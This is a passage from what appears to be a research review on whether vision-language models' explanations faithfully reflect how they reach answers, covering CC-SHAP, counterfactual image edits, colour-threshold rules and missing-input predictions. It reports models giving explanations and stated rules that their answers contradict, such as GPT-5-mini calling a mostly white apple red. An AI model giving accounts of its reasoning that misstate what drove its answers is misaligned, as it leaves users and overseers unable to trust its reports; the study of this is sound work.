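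mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, used text and images in nearly the same proportions for both outputs, and had by far the highest CC-SHAP. But similar proportions do not guarantee similar inputs. On VALSE, a benchmark where a model chooses between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one, its text share was 87% for answers and 85% for explanations, yet its CC-SHAP was only 0.12. The other three models averaged between −0.04 and −0.06 there.

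These results do not suggest that merging reliably aligns the two outputs. Standard e-UG's average similarity on VQA-X corresponds to a cosine of about 0.16, and on VQA two of the merged models did better than that and two did worse. The comparison is loose because Ambsdorf used different questions, a different attribution method, and separate scores for text and images.

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that measures like CC-SHAP do not examine a model's internals in depth, and suggest that future studies do so. This should be easier with a merged model than with e-UG, because a merged model computes the answer and the explanation in the same layers. Researchers could alter the same internal feature while the model writes each one, and compare the effects.

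### Editing what the explanation mentions

Another way to test an explanation is to change the visual feature given as the main reason for the answer. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, using 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. A model answers a question and explains its answer, naming the most important visual feature. A language model then identifies that feature from the explanation and writes instructions for changing it, and an image editor carries them out. For example, if a model identifies someone as a doctor and gives the stethoscope as the reason, the editor might replace the stethoscope with red headphones.

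The first model then answers and explains again. A judge, also a language model, gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and one if the new explanation acknowledges it. The score for each edit is the product of the two, so it is zero if either point is missing.

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation acknowledges it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
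| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

Even the best model failed about a third of the time. But the scores depend heavily on which language model writes the edits and judges the results. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop half as large as the gap between the best and worst models' scores in the table. Changing the image editor affected the scores much less.

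The test can also pass an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model answers "tennis" because of the court but gives the rackets as its reason, and the editor removes the rackets. The model still answers "tennis" and now mentions the net. A judge could reasonably award full marks, since the answer fits the edited picture and the explanation reflects the change. But the unchanged answer is evidence that the original explanation was wrong. A stricter test would count how often the answer changes when the feature given as the reason is removed, and compare this with how often it changes when other features are removed.

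### Stating a rule and then breaking it

Colours allow a more precise test because a model's rule can be expressed as a number. For *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made about 20,000 line drawings with between 0% and 100% of an object's pixels coloured. They prompted five models for each object's colour and for the share of its pixels that must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. An answer follows the rule if it is the colour when the share reaches the model's stated threshold, and "white" when the share is below it.

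GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a well-known colour. In one case it gave a threshold of 50%, stated that an apple's pixels were mostly white, and still answered "red". Qwen3.5-9B followed its rule as little as about 20% of the time when objects had their usual colours. When the drawings had no colour, four of the five models still named one for 15% to 25% of the objects with a well-known colour, but never for abstract shapes.

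Prior knowledge of objects' usual colours, such as that apples are red, evidently affected the models' answers, although their stated rules leave it out. At matched amounts of visible colour, the models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 25 to 32 points for the other four. The amount of white space in the drawings therefore can't fully explain why the models broke their rules. Errors in estimating the coloured share can't fully explain it either, since GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that share accurately when asked.

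Nemitz and colleagues contrast the models with 173 people, whom they describe, somewhat generously, as faithful to their rules. People's stated thresholds averaged 60% when given before seeing the pictures and 52% when given after, but in practice they switched at about 33% and 26%. Judged by their stated thresholds, they followed their rules about 30% of the time at worst. The figure stays above 80% only when the threshold is inferred from their behaviour. Nemitz and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people tried to follow their rules but overestimated how much colour they saw. The better contrast is that people, unlike the models, treated apples and abstract shapes alike.

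The models' rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold for objects with strong colour associations rose from 30% for uncoloured drawings to over 60% for fully coloured ones. A model that changes its rule for each picture is probably making up a new rule each time rather than reporting one it already uses.

### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Javadov and colleagues tested whether ten models could predict what they would answer with more or less input. In the film-genre task, the models rarely predicted that a missing summary or poster would change their answer. Three other tasks showed the same tendency less strongly. Two used mathematics problems that could be given as text or as a picture with the same content. The third used 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views divided into two sets of three.

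| Task | Answers predicted to change (median) | Answers that changed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a function even or odd? | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Predicting no change is sensible for the mathematics problems, because the second version adds no information. But the models did not process both versions equally well, and their predictions did not seem to account for this. On the flow problems, their answers implied that either version alone was enough in 88.3% of cases, when this was true in 54.6%.

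The models could also mark their input as insufficient to settle the question. These warnings were usually correct. On the film task, the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of the cases with a warning. But only 13.9% of the answers that changed came with a warning, compared with 58.6% on the driving questions.

Part of this gap comes from the prompt, which included a sentence allowing models to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. For two models, removing that sentence raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all four alternative wordings, answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 settings. Asking for a self-report also changed some answers, but the gap remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same template on both sides of the comparison.

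The models were good at locating the evidence for an answer, but less good at describing what their own answers depended on. This is much like the difference between a good justification and a faithful explanation. Annotators had marked which camera set contained the evidence for each driving question. When a model's account named a single set, it was the marked one 97.3% of the time. When only one set led the model to the same answer as all six views, that set was the marked one 86.9% of the time.

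Javadov and colleagues add that their results concern only what models do, and suggest that interpretability research could help to explain how they do it.

### Evidence that explanations help people predict a model

The best evidence in favour of merged models' explanations comes from text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of, for example, a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

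$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5% and absolute accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations helped more than those written for the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations are only plausible stories, since a stronger model should be able to write an equally plausible one.

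Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. A simpler cause is also possible. If a model's weights give age a large influence on its diagnoses, the same weights may make it mention age in its explanations. The explanation would then be informative even if the model never used the features behind that answer to produce it. This would be a benefit of merging the two models, one that e-UG's GPT-2 could not get from UNITER.

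Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

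It is unclear how far these results apply to images. The inputs were short lists of named attributes, such as age and blood pressure, so an explanation could name the ones that mattered. A photograph has no such list, and a model may rely on details that it does not put into words. The colour and missing-input tests are less encouraging, but they require the model to give an exact threshold or the answer to a different input, which is harder than giving a general sense of what matters. Repeating Mayne and colleagues' test with pairs of similar photographs would give a better comparison.

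### Explaining first in a merged model

A merged model can also write the explanation before the answer. In the text-only systems that explained first, the second network received only the explanation, so the answer had to depend on it. A merged model still has the image and the question as input when it answers, so the explanation can affect the answer but doesn't have to.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared the two orders on VQA:

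| Model | Accuracy, answer first | Accuracy, explanation first | CC-SHAP, answer first | CC-SHAP, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 31% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 26% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 39% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 84% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Explaining before answering did not make the answer and the explanation depend on more similar inputs. It also made three models much less accurate, but mPLUG-Owl3 lost only two points, so the large drops are probably a weakness of older models.

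They also altered the reasoning that the first three models gave before answering. The table shows how often this changed the answer when the models chose between a correct and an incorrect caption for a photograph.

| Change to the reasoning | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 22% | 36% | 40% |
| Partly replaced with filler | 22% | 36% | 35% |
| Mistake added | 23% | 36% | 38% |
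| Paraphrased | 23% | 36% | 37% |

Paraphrasing the reasoning, which should preserve its meaning, changed the answers as often as the changes in the first three rows did. Those three rows are usually read as a sign of faithfulness, since an answer that depends on the reasoning should change when the reasoning goes wrong. The paraphrasing result suggests that the models reacted to the disturbance rather than to what the reasoning said. The averages on VALSE follow nearly the same pattern. The models got these easy choices right at least 98% of the time, so they may have had little need for reasoning. On the free-form questions, most of these tests gave scores of almost exactly 0% or 100%, probably because they counted any change in wording as a new answer.

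Newer models have not clearly benefited from reasoning first either. Javadov and colleagues reran their tests on two small Gemma 4 models with reasoning switched on. The models' claims that a particular input would have been enough were wrong 24.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% without reasoning. Nemitz and colleagues asked models for colour rules in four ways, including before the model saw the picture and after it had answered. Familiar colours made models less faithful to their rules in all four cases.
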